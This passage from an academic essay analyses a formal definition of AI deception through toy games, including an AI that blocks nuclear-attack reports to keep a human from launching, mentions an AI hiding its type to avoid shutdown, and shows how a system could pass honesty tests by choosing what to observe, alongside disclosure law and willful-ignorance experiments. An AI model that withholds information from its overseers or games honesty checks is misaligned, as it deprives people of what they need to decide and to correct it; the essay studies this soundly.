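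To hide reports of an attack at a prior of 0.3, such an AI also has to block all-clears, even though they do it no harm. If it blocked only the reports of an attack, a human who knew its policy would understand that a missing report meant an attack, and she would launch.

One equilibrium is therefore for the AI to read and block every report. The human receives no reports, still puts the probability of an attack at 0.3 and holds fire. The AI's payoff is 1, the maximum, so it has no reason to change. Her payoff is 0.4. Her actions and both payoffs are the same as with the AI that cannot read. The verdict is also the same, because delivering the reports of an attack would change what she does and leave the AI worse off, and because she would launch 30 per cent of the time if she could see V.

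The AI doesn't have to block quite everything. Suppose it blocks every report of an attack and a share b of the all-clears. When nothing arrives, the probability of an attack is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b).

This is 0.3 if b is 1 and about 0.46 if b is 1/2. It reaches 0.5 when b is 3/7, so the AI can let through up to 4/7 of the all-clears without giving the human a reason to launch when nothing arrives. Her actions and the verdict are the same in all of these equilibria.

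If b is 0, however, the AI blocks only reports of an attack, and this policy is also part of an equilibrium, in which the human launches whenever no report arrives. The AI has no reason to block an all-clear, since that would cause a launch that both of them want to avoid. It also gains nothing by letting a report of an attack through, since the human launches either way. She launches exactly when an attack is coming and gets 1, while the AI gets 0.4.

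This AI's policy is truthful by the definition, even though it suppresses every warning of a nuclear attack. As with the reversed policy in the shutdown game, this depends on the human knowing the policy. An officer new to the system who took the absence of a report to mean there was nothing to report would do much worse.

At a prior of 0.7, an AI that has read the report cannot keep the human uninformed. If it blocked everything, she would launch every time, and the AI would do better to deliver the all-clears. Once it delivers them, only reports of an attack can be missing, so she is right to launch when nothing arrives. She therefore acts as she would if she could see V. The payoffs are −0.4 for the AI and 1 for her, as in the unread case, and the AI has no incentive to deceive her.

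| Prior | The AI | What the human does | AI's utility | Human's utility | Incentive to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Cannot read, blocks everything | Never launches | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Reads, blocks everything | Never launches | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Reads, blocks only reports of an attack | Launches if an attack is coming | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| 0.7 | Cannot read, delivers everything | Launches if an attack is coming | −0.4 | 1 | No |
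| 0.7 | Reads, delivers at least the all-clears | Launches if an attack is coming | −0.4 | 1 | No |

These results depend on the AI being unable to forge a report. Antos and Pfeffer describe a card game in which one player sees a card marked high, medium or low and tells a second player what it is, truthfully or not. The second player wins $10 for guessing the card correctly. The first gets $10, $5 or $2 depending on whether the guess is high, medium or low, whatever the card is. The first player has no reason to let the message depend on the card, so the second player ignores it. An AI that wrote its own summary of the intelligence report would be in the same position. It would want to send the all-clear every time, so the human would ignore the summary, and at a prior of 0.7 she would always launch. The AI would then get −1 instead of −0.4. It can talk her out of a mistaken launch only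 because she knows it couldn't have written the all-clear itself.

### What the human can learn from silence

If the AI can't read the reports, the human learns nothing about the attack when no report arrives. The AI can't tell warnings from all-clears, so it blocks both at the same rate, whether it blocks every report or chooses at random. If it blocks a share c of all reports, the probability of an attack when nothing arrives is 0.3c / (0.3c + 0.7c), which is 0.3 whatever c is. If the AI can read the reports, that probability can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, depending on which reports it blocks.

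(This assumes that the AI has no other evidence about the attack. If it had seen satellite pictures that the human hadn't, its decision to block could depend on them, and she might then learn something from a missing report that the AI had never opened.)

So deliberate concealment and blind denial get the same verdict when the AI that can read blocks enough good news to make its silence uninformative. If it blocks so little good news that the human can infer bad news from silence, the AI that knows the truth has no incentive to deceive, while the ignorant one still does.

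An AI that has not read the reports also blocks them more dependably than one that has. An AI that reads every report gains nothing by blocking an all-clear, because the human would hold fire either way. Since it is indifferent, a very small change to its utility can change what it does. Suppose it gains an extra 0.01 for each report it delivers. It now strictly prefers to deliver every all-clear, so a missing report can only mean an attack, and the human launches if nothing arrives. Blocking an attack report then no longer prevents a launch, so the AI delivers those too, and the equilibrium in which it kept the human uninformed no longer exists.

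The same bonus would have no effect on an AI that cannot read the reports. At a prior of 0.3, it gets 1 by blocking and would get 0.41 by delivering, so it would keep blocking unless the bonus exceeded 0.6. The bonus doesn't lead it to let harmless reports through, because it can't tell which reports are harmless. This should worry anyone who assumes that a system must know a secret to be good at keeping it.

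### The case for so wide a definition

Ward and colleagues point out that a definition based on honesty would avoid the verdict on the AI that cannot read. It would exclude revealing/denying, since this AI has not observed the report. They keep the wider definition because safety-critical uses call for a high level of assurance. They argue that honesty gives a weaker guarantee, because a system could satisfy some definitions of honesty and still deceive people by manipulating its own beliefs.

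The report game illustrates their argument more simply, with an AI that doesn't need to manipulate anything. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the AI reads every report and blocks them all. It would presumably fail an honesty test that covered silence, since it doesn't signal something it has observed. Its developers could make it pass by cutting off its access to the contents of the reports. The AI would still block them, the human would be no better informed, and she would still hold fire on the 30 per cent of occasions when she would have wanted to launch. A guarantee of honesty is therefore of very little use here to a commander who needs the reports.

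However, Ward and colleagues concede that the generality of their definition is "both a strength and a weakness", and the report game shows how its imprecision can mislead. An engineer who learned only that the system had an incentive to deceive the human about an attack might search its internal workings for hidden knowledge of the attack. This might succeed if the system reads the reports, but a system that can't read them would have no such knowledge to find, and asking it to disclose everything it knew would not help either. Taking away the system's power to block reports would work in both cases.

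Under the definition, it also doesn't matter whether the AI is open about what it is doing. At the equilibrium, the human already acts as though she knows that the AI blocks every report, so announcing this policy to her in advance would change neither her behaviour nor the verdict. If someone said plainly, "I am not going to pass on your mail, and I haven't opened it", most people would hesitate to call that deception, even if they would want someone else to handle their mail.

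## An inspector who cannot look and one who chooses not to

The AI in the report game blocked a document that somebody had already written. Often there is no document to block. Someone could find out a fact and pass it on but doesn't bother to, and another person acts without knowing it.

Suppose a buyer is considering a used car at a fixed price. Its brakes are sound (V = 1) with probability 0.8 and faulty (V = −1) with probability 0.2. An inspector at the garage can examine the brakes and give her the result, or leave them unexamined. She then buys the car (D_T = 1) or declines it (D_T = −1), and her utility is V·D_T. The inspector has no stake in her decision, so his utility is 0 minus the cost of any examination. Ward and colleagues do not discuss this game, but the verdicts below follow from applying their definitions to it.

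If the buyer gets no result, buying gives her an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she buys. If she gets a result, she buys only sound cars and her utility is 1.

### The same silence at different prices

In the first case, the garage has no ramp or instruments, so the inspector cannot examine anything, and the buyer takes every car. The inspector's policy is not truthful, because she would turn down one car in five if she could see the brakes. But nothing he does can change her decision. Even if he paid 0.01 to hand her a blank sheet of paper, she would learn nothing from it and still buy. He therefore has no incentive to influence her, and so none to signal or deceive.

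Now suppose the inspector has a ramp, and examining the brakes lowers his payoff by 0.01 because of the lost time. Whatever the buyer does, he gets 0 if he doesn't examine them and −0.01 if he does, so he doesn't examine them at any equilibrium. Examining the brakes and reporting their condition would be worse for him and would lead her to decline the faulty cars, so he has an incentive to influence her. If she could see the brakes, she would buy exactly the sound cars and his conduct would make no difference, so he has an incentive to signal their condition. Since she now buys every car but would decline a fifth of them if she could see the brakes, he has an incentive to deceive her.

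If looking costs the inspector nothing, all his policies give him 0, so not checking the brakes is a best response, as is every other policy. He then has no incentive to influence or deceive the buyer, like the AI in the vault when it earns the same whatever it says. Yet he leaves the brakes unchecked, just as the inspector with the 0.01 cost does, and she buys the same faulty cars.

| Examining the brakes | What the inspector does | What the buyer does | Truthful policy | Incentive to deceive |
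|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is impossible | Nothing | Buys every car | No | No |
| Costs him 0.01 | Leaves them alone | Buys every car | No | Yes |
| Costs him nothing | Leaves them alone | Buys every car | No | No |
| Costs him nothing | Looks and reports | Buys only sound cars | Yes | No |
| Earns him 0.01 | Looks and reports | Buys only sound cars | Yes | No |

The definition requires an alternative that the signaller strictly disprefers and that would have changed what the target did. Neither inspector has such an alternative. If the inspector has no instruments, none of his alternatives would change the target's decision, and if he can look for free, there are none that he disprefers.

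This does not depend on the inspector's ignorance. Suppose he has already examined the car and knows the brakes are failing. If telling the buyer would cost him nothing and he is indifferent to what happens to her, he can stay silent and still have no incentive to deceive her. Most people would find his silence far worse than that of the man who wanted to save 0.01.

### The idle bystander

One objection is that a cost of 0.01 cannot turn a bystander, inspector or not, into a deceiver. Suppose a thousand people walk past the garage. Each could check the brakes at a cost of 0.01 and tell the buyer, but none cares whether she buys, so none checks. Any one of them could have changed her decision, so each has an incentive to deceive her about the brakes. If the garage then pays one of them, a mechanic, to check and report to her, the other 999 no longer have that incentive, because she already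 knows what they could have told her.

The verdict is also odd when the cost is large, because Ward and colleagues' definition takes account of whether looking has a cost but not of how large the cost is. If examining the brakes would cost the inspector a million, he still has an incentive to deceive her by leaving them alone, and he lacks that incentive only if examining them is impossible. Evans and colleagues' notion of a negligent falsehood at least allows for degrees, because it depends on what a system could feasibly have recognised.

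A defender can reply that the definition concerns incentives, and that even a tiny cost changes those. If looking costs a utility-maximising system 0.01, it leaves the buyer uninformed at every equilibrium. If looking is free, she learns about the brakes at some equilibria but not at others, and the system's utility doesn't favour either kind. An engineer predicting what training will produce should treat these two systems differently. The remedy is also small, since a payment of 0.02 for each examination would make the inspector look at every car.

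This explains well why the two verdicts differ, but it is a much weaker reason to call the inspector's incentive an incentive to *deceive*. The inspector gains nothing from the buyer's ignorance, so the defender has to concede that any deception is only a side effect, as in the SmartVault.

One could also add a measure of the incentive's strength, such as the smallest payment that would make the truthful policy as good for the signaller as the policy it follows. This is 0.01 for the inspector, 0.6 for the AI that blocks unread reports (when the prior probability of an attack is 0.3), and 9 for the AI that hides its type to avoid shutdown. Utilities in different games have no common unit, so these figures can't be ranked, but a designer who sets the rewards for one system could use its figure directly.

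A rule could count a failure to look only when looking would cost less than the information is worth to the buyer, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This would excuse the inspector who faces a cost of a million, but not the passers-by, whose cost is only 0.01. The inspector seems to differ from the passers-by in that inspecting cars is his job, and the game does not represent jobs or duties.

### Staying ignorant so as to have nothing to disclose

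Unlike the inspector, a seller usually cares whether the buyer knows about the brakes. Suppose a seller takes the inspector's place and gets 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. Looking is free, but the law requires him to tell her whatever he finds. He sells every car if he doesn't look, but only 80 per cent of the cars if he does, because he has to report the faults. So he doesn't look, and if she asks, he can honestly answer that he knows of no fault.

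The seller has an incentive to deceive the buyer under Ward and colleagues' definition, because looking would leave him worse off and would change what she buys. Yet he has fully complied with the duty to disclose, which covers only what he knows. If faults were so common that she would not buy a car he hadn't inspected, he would want to look, because each sound car he found would be an extra sale.

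A duty of this kind can therefore reduce how much people find out. In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined the acquisition and disclosure of information when acquiring it costs nothing. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that the right rule depends on whether the buyer or the seller investigates. People who may keep quiet have a stronger incentive than is good for society to acquire information, some of which is only foreknowledge and makes nothing more valuable. It is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they know, but buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. A mining company would have little reason to survey a farm for copper if it had to tell the farmer what it found before making an offer.

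Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's result for sellers assumes sellers and buyers are equally informed before anyone investigates. But owners often know more about their property than buyers do at that stage, and mandatory disclosure then no longer gives the best possible outcome.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can each pay to learn how much harm their product will do. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish what it learns. Under voluntary disclosure, it may keep quiet, and consumers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested.

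In one of their examples, the harm is 4 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75, which averages 5.5. Nine in ten consumers value the product at 5 before subtracting the harm, and the rest value it at 7. Production is free. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

Suppose disclosure is mandatory. An untested product is worth 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 to most consumers, so they don't buy it. The firm sells only to the one consumer in ten who values it at 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, and earns an average of 0.15 per consumer. If it tests and finds a harm of 4, it can charge 1, sell to everyone and earn 1 per consumer. If it finds a harm of 6, it sells only to the one in ten, at 1, and earns 0.1 per consumer. Testing therefore raises its average profit from 0.15 to 0.325. No firm tests, because this gain of 0.175 is less than the cost of the cheapest test.

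If disclosure is voluntary, firms with cheap tests use them and hide the bad results. The silent firms are a mixture of those that haven't tested and those hiding bad results, and consumers estimate their average harm at about 5.71. A silent firm can charge only 1.29, which earns it 0.129.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the firm doesn't test | 0.150 | 0.129 |
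| Profit if it finds a harm of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Profit if it finds a harm of 6 | 0.100 | 0.129 |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test | None | Those that can test for 0.2 |
| Social welfare | 0.150 | 0.163 |

The duty discourages testing in two ways. A firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result. If it doesn't test, consumers no longer suspect it of hiding one, because they know that a silent firm has nothing to report. In this example, each effect accounts for half of the drop from 0.218 to 0.175.

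The higher welfare under voluntary disclosure comes from the products that turn out safer, which most consumers would otherwise have passed up. But welfare here means total value minus harm and costs, regardless of who pays whom. Under voluntary disclosure, some consumers pay 1.29 for a product that the firm knows is worth 1 to them. Their loss doesn't change the total, because the firm gains what they lose. So a rule can do better on this measure even while firms conceal known harms from customers.

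The conclusion also depends on the numbers. Polinsky and Shavell give a second example, in which the lower harm has a probability of 0.8. Testing is then worth 0.22 to a firm under mandatory disclosure and 0.53 under voluntary disclosure. Both figures exceed 0.2, so the same firms test under either rule. Mandatory disclosure then helps consumers choose better and raises welfare from 0.7 to 0.79. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that separates the two kinds of case.

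Strictly applied, Ward and colleagues' definition would not count a firm in this model as having an incentive to deceive, whether it avoided testing or hid a result. A firm that sets its own price can influence customers even if they know the exact harm, so it has no signalling incentive. The gift in the shutdown game likewise has some influence on a target who sees the fact. The used-car seller has a signalling incentive only because his price is fixed.

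Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, because requiring disclosure would then not discourage firms from testing. Existing rules require only some tests. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Such duties to find out raise their own questions, which are sharpest in the law on prosecutors. Another approach is to make firms pay for any harm their products cause, even if they weren't careless. Consumers in the model then don't need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them, but the firm still wants to know it to set its price.

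### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Firms avoid tests because the results could reduce their sales. People also avoid learning a fact when all they could lose is their excuse for being selfish. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants divide money between themselves and a stranger. Option A paid the participant $6 and option B paid $5. In one version of the game, A gave the stranger $1 and B gave the stranger $5, so being fair cost the participant a dollar. In the other version, the stranger's payments were swapped, so A was better for both.

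When participants knew they were in the version with the conflict, 74 per cent gave up the dollar. A second group knew only that each version was equally likely, and could click a button to find out which they were in. In this group, 44 per cent did not click, and only 37 per cent of all those in the version with the conflict gave up the dollar. Dana and colleagues concluded that much of the generosity in such experiments comes from a dislike of appearing unfair, to oneself or others, and not from caring about a fair result.

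Clicking a button takes a little effort and delays the payment, so these participants might have been like the inspector who saves 0.01. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this by making the two choices equally laborious. Participants had to open either a folder that revealed the stranger's payments or one that didn't, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53 per cent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of those took the extra dollar, so the trouble of looking cannot explain the result. In the version with the conflict, 78 per cent chose fairly when they had full information and 22 per cent when they could avoid it. The exact percentages mean little, because the experiment had 54 students and only half of them made the decisions.

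*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, supports the finding but reports a smaller effect. It pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have obtained, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants received the information, compared with a drop of 37 points in the original experiment.

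A more recent review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 per cent, stayed ignorant across 14 published studies of this game, with rates in individual studies ranging from 16 to 73 per cent. Some of the variation has a clear cause, such as the price of the information or of being fair, and time pressure makes ignorance more common. Other causes are harder to interpret. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they were shown the information unless they declined it. Putting the two decisions on separate screens reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another. Grossman and Hua caution that inattention or limited memory may account for a sizeable part of what looks like deliberate avoidance.

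These experiments are not direct evidence about deceiving others. The stranger makes no decision, so the missing fact could not have changed what the stranger did, which leaves no actions to compare under Ward and colleagues' definition. The participant also has no duty to pass on what she learns. If she misleads anyone, it is herself or someone who later judges her conduct. Grossman and Hua cite evidence that ignorance can protect people from blame. The experiments do make the case of the used-car seller more plausible, since they show that many people will decline free information when it would put pressure on them to act against their interests. To test that case itself, an experimenter would have to let the stranger accept or refuse the deal and require participants to disclose whatever they had looked at.

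### Being honest by choosing what to see

Ward and colleagues object that an honest system could still deceive people by manipulating its own beliefs, but they give no example and do not say which definition of honesty they mean. However, they equate an agent's beliefs with its observations, and an agent can manipulate its observations just by choosing what to look at, as the seller does by not inspecting the brakes.

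The seller can do better by looking selectively. Suppose 60 per cent of the cars are faulty, so the buyer declines every car unless she gets some reassurance. The seller can choose between a thorough test, which detects every fault, and a lenient one, which passes every sound car and half of the faulty ones. He must report the result, and the buyer knows which test he used.

| Test | Cars he sells | Sound cars among those sold | Buyer's utility |
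|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 0.2 |
| Lenient | 70% | 57% | 0.4 |
| Thorough | 40% | 100% | 1 |

He chooses the lenient test. When a car passes, the probability that it is sound is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, which is what he and the buyer both believe. He has concealed nothing he observed and stated nothing he disbelieves. But the thorough test would be worse for him and would change what she buys. She now buys half of the faulty cars, but she would decline them all if she could see the brakes. By the truthfulness criterion, he therefore has an incentive to deceive her, although he would pass an honesty test.

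More crudely, an AI system could read a damaging record, delete its only copy and then answer accurately that it has no information on the matter. A definition of honesty that covered everything the system had ever observed would count this as dishonest, which is presumably why Ward and colleagues refer only to "some definition". Even that broad definition would not rule out a system that had learned never to open such records, or one that always chose the lenient test. Evans and colleagues worried about a further step, strategic delusion, in which training rewards lead a system to believe the falsehood it states.

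Someone who prefers an honesty standard could add a requirement about how an agent forms its beliefs, for instance that it must not avoid evidence because of what the evidence might show. That would cover the seller, who avoids looking in order to make the sale, and would excuse the inspector who only wants to save 0.01. But it brings back motive, which Ward and colleagues wanted to leave out. A requirement that ignored motive would have to state how much looking is enough, because the used-car seller could meet a bare duty to test the brakes by using the lenient test.

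## A letter burned unread: deceived, or only kept in the dark

Nora thinks there is a 0.3 chance that her employer will move her job to another city. By Friday she has to decide whether to renew the lease on the flat she shares with Felix. If the job is moving, she will want to leave, and Felix will have to pay the whole rent. On Tuesday a letter arrives with the employer's decision. Felix doesn't know what it says, but he knows that only one of the two possible answers could lead her to move out, so he burns the letter unopened. Nora hasn't thought about whether the letter has come, and she renews the lease.

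Felix is in the same position as the AI that blocked the intelligence report, and the truthfulness criterion gives the same result. He has an incentive to deceive Nora about her job, because she would have chosen differently 30 per cent of the time if she had known the decision about it. But Nora has no new false belief, since she believes on Friday exactly what she believed on Monday. Burning the letter only prevented her from acquiring a true belief.

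### Preventing a true belief

Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that one can deceive someone without giving her a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they distinguished positive deception, in which the victim gains or keeps a false belief, from negative deception, in which the victim loses a true belief or never gets it. Hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone won't read about a distant earthquake is negative deception. Chisholm and Feehan also counted letting such things happen as deception, which they called deception by omission. On their view, Felix would have deceived Nora by omission if he had seen the letter slip behind a radiator and left it there.

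Their definition covers the burning because it includes causing another person to "be prevented from acquiring a true belief". It doesn't require the deceiver to know or intend anything, so a postman who drops the letter down a drain without noticing has also deceived Nora. The encyclopedia's narrower version adds the word "intentionally", which excludes the postman but not Felix.

James Mahon objected that negative deception is not deception, because nobody ends up mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The encyclopedia illustrates the point with the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships, making them ignorant without deceiving them. The example is imperfect, because a client who runs into a former partner will presumably have the false belief that they are a stranger.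 But the distinction is old, and Chisholm and Feehan themselves admitted that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, keeps the requirement that deception produce a false belief, so on his account Felix hasn't deceived Nora, because she didn't form one. Felix's ignorance isn't the reason, since Michael was just as ignorant when he vouched for the bridge. But Michael gave Gertrude a belief she could be wrong about, while Felix only kept information from Nora.

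The choice of word can affect how people judge Felix. Mahon observes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. Saying "he only kept her in the dark" can therefore seem to excuse him. It doesn't excuse him, because burning someone else's letter is wrong whether or not it deceives her.

### Keeping someone in the dark

Don Fallis argues in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark* that you keep X in the dark about P exactly when "you intentionally cause X not to have a true belief that P". Earlier philosophers, including Sissela Bok and Carson, had analysed this in terms of withholding or concealing information. Fallis objects that their analyses leave out clear cases and describe ways of keeping someone in the dark rather than defining it.

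Felix's case gives some support to that objection. He can't withhold the employer's decision from Nora as a colleague who had heard it could, because he doesn't know what it is. He can only withhold or destroy the letter that contains it. Fallis's condition is about what X ends up without, and does not require the person responsible to know anything about P.

The condition also covers ordinary deception, since having a false belief is one way of lacking a true one. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* gives the example of James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, who answered "No sir" when Congress asked whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. It treats his answer as a lie told to keep the public ignorant. It also counts keeping someone ignorant as making her ignorant. Felix does at least this, and the remaining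 question is whether he also deceives.

*To Say the Least* (Dynel, 2020) examines when withholding information amounts to deception. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers in a cooperative conversation give as much information as it requires and don't say what they believe to be false. A speaker who covertly gives too little can lead the hearer to infer something the speaker believes to be false. Suppose Nora asks whether there was any post, and Felix answers, "There's a gas bill on the table." His answer is true, but she will conclude that nothing else came, and he knows that something did.

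If an untruthful meaning is one the speaker believes to be false, Felix can't convey one about the job just by keeping quiet, because he has no belief about the employer's decision. So Dynel's account seems to cover his silence about the letter but not his part in Nora's ignorance of what it said.

### Hiding that and hiding whether

Fallis states his condition for a single proposition P, but Felix doesn't know which proposition he is hiding. "Felix hid from Nora that her job was moving" can be true only if the job was moving, and it suggests that he knew. "Felix hid from Nora whether her job was moving" has neither implication. Because Felix has no idea whether the job is moving, he can set out to hide whether it is, but not that it is.

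Suppose the letter said that the job was moving. Then Felix caused Nora not to have a true belief that p. He seems to have done so intentionally, even though he didn't know that p was true. A shopkeeper who locks up at night to keep burglars out intentionally keeps out the one who tries the handle, even if the shopkeeper never learns of the attempt. Felix likewise meant to stop any bad news the letter might contain.

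Now suppose the letter said that the job was staying. Then p is false, so nobody can have a true belief that p, and if Felix kept Nora in the dark about anything, it was about not-p. But he would have been delighted for her to learn that. He stopped her only because he couldn't tell whether the news was good or bad, and it is much less clear that he kept this news from her intentionally. So if keeping someone in the dark is defined for one proposition, whether Felix did it may depend on the contents of a letter that neither of them has read.

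One repair is to define keeping someone in the dark in terms of a question instead of a proposition. Keeping her in the dark about a question would then mean intentionally causing her not to have a true answer to it. Felix does this whatever the letter said, because he blocked every answer in order to block the unwelcome one.

Secrecy raises the same difficulty. In *Secrets and Privacy*, Dentith (2023) describes it as a relation between a keeper, a set of propositions and the people the keeper hides them from. Dentith also writes of controlling access to "information that only we are privy to". Felix isn't privy to the employer's decision, so it can hardly be his secret. His secret is that a letter came and he burned it. Dentith points out that we can know someone is keeping a secret without knowing its content. If Felix confessed, Nora would know that he had kept something from her but not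 what it was, and he couldn't tell her.

Ward and colleagues' definition is stated for a variable rather than a proposition, so it needs no change on this point. The variable V has a value whichever way the employer decided.

### Signals and probabilities

Nora doesn't firmly believe either that her job is staying or that it is moving, so degrees of belief may suit her case better. Fallis extends his analysis to them, and most work on deceptive signals uses probabilities. Much of it starts from a type of game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver then chooses an action. Felix observes nothing about the job, but one can treat the missing letter as a signal that he sends whether the job is staying or moving.

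In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis examine in detail an influential definition from a 2010 book by Brian Skyrms. On Skyrms's definition, a signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Felix would have burned the letter whatever it said, so its absence is not evidence for or against a move. The probability of a move stays at 0.3, so there is no misinformation.

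Fallis and Peter Lewis think Skyrms's definition of misinformation is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. By Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, because one of the two remaining cups is also empty and its probability has gone up, even though you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender also benefits from it in a way that makes her sending it no accident.

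One of Skyrms's games, to which Fallis and Lewis add a story, shows the difference. In the story, an animal species has three equally common types of female: terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic. A male who knows that a female is amphibious mates with her in the water, which is worth 10 to him and 2 to her. If she sends the same signal as a terrestrial female, he can't tell which of the two she is and takes her to the beach, which is worth 8 to him and 10 to her. Under Skyrms's definition, this is deception, because her signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis disagree, because the signal correctly rules out the aquatic type and leaves the male better informed.

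The comparison with Felix is awkward for Skyrms. The amphibious female counts as a deceiver even though she gives the male some true and useful information, while Felix gives Nora no such information and does not count as one.

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects to Fallis and Lewis's revision for a different reason. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists regard this kind of mimicry as a core example of deception. But once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimics, the signal makes the probabilities more accurate, because it correctly indicates that a firefly of one kind or the other is nearby. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then not deceptive.

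Birch's own definition is based on exploitation. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds with behaviour that benefits the receiver in a state of the world other than the actual one, and does so because of that benefit and because the signal raises that state's probability. A male *Photinus* firefly approaches because approaching benefits him when a female of his own species is there, and the signal raises the probability that she is.

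Felix nearly meets these conditions. If the job is moving, Nora renews the lease only because renewing is better for her when the job is staying. But the missing letter would also have to raise the probability that the job is staying, and that probability remains 0.7. Birch adds that the signal must belong to a strategy that selection has maintained, so burning one letter wouldn't qualify anyway.

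Another approach starts from what the sender expects. A message could count as deceptive if the sender expects it to make the truth more surprising to the receiver. The usual measure of surprise, for someone who learns a fact to which she gave probability q, is −log₂ q bits. This is 0 if she was already certain of it and 1 if she gave it even odds. Nora would be surprised by 1.74 bits to learn that her job is moving and by 0.51 bits to learn that it is staying. Felix also puts the chance of a move at 0.3, so he expects her surprise to be

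0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.88 bits.

| What Felix does | Nora's probability of a move | Expected surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Burns the letter | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Burns it and assures her that the job is staying | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Gives her the letter | 0 or 1 | 0 |

If he assures her that the job is staying and she believes him enough to lower her probability that it isn't to 0.1, he expects the truth to surprise her more than it would have otherwise. By this criterion he deceives her even though he doesn't know what the employer decided, because the criterion only requires him to have a probability of his own. Burning the letter in silence isn't deceptive, because it leaves the expected surprise at 0.88.

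### Compared with what?

Burning the letter leaves Nora no worse informed than she was on Monday, but 0.88 bits worse informed than someone who has read it. The probabilistic tests for misleading signals all use the first comparison. Ward and colleagues use the second, although they compare actions rather than probabilities.

Skyrms uses both. Fallis and Lewis explain that he decides whether the sender has benefited and the receiver has lost by comparing their payoffs with what they would have been if the receiver had known the true state. Suppose that the right decision about the lease is worth 1 to Nora and the wrong one −1. She gets 0.4 on average without the letter and would get 1 with it, so on this comparison she has lost 0.6. Felix therefore harms her by Skyrms's standard, and the only reason he doesn't count as deceiving her is that he hasn't changed her probabilities.

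Other writers measure harm differently or leave it out. Shea and colleagues, whose account Birch reviews, compare the outcome with the payoffs that sender and receiver would get if the receiver acted without any signal. By that measure, Nora has lost nothing. Birch does not require harm. Adult pied babblers, a southern African bird, lead fledglings away from predators with a call that the fledglings associate with food, and Birch argues that this deceives the fledglings even though it helps them.

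Using prior probabilities as the baseline favours people who conceal everything. Another of Fallis and Lewis's examples shows how much this can matter. Two states are equally likely, and the sender can reveal the state, send a mix of signals that includes misleading ones, or always send the same signal. Fallis and Lewis give the sender's average payoffs, and the receiver's can be worked out from the same game.

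| The sender's strategy | Misleading signals | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the state | None | 6 | 10 |
| Mixes informative and misleading signals | Some | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Always sends the same signal | None | 12 | 6 |

The receiver does worse with the sender who reveals nothing than with the one who sometimes misleads him. Fallis and Lewis accept that a sender can be sneaky without deceiving anyone, and they would say that the uninformative sender only keeps the receiver in the dark. They also note that some researchers count preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception, and for this wider view they cite, among others, a 2015 paper by Fallis.

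Comparing Nora with a fully informed person has its own drawback. Suppose the letter contains only a manager's forecast of the employer's decision, which is right four times in five whatever the decision is. A neighbour finds the letter and takes it to Nora because he likes being thanked. She follows the forecast and makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time. Burning the letter would have been worse for the neighbour and would have changed what she did. If she had already known the employer's decision, he would have had no influence on her, and she acts differently from someone who knows it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, he therefore has an incentive to deceive her about her job, although he has given her all the information available.

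This result no longer holds if V stands for the forecast instead of the employer's decision, since the neighbour's policy is completely truthful about the forecast. But then someone has to choose which fact V should stand for, and the definition doesn't specify how.

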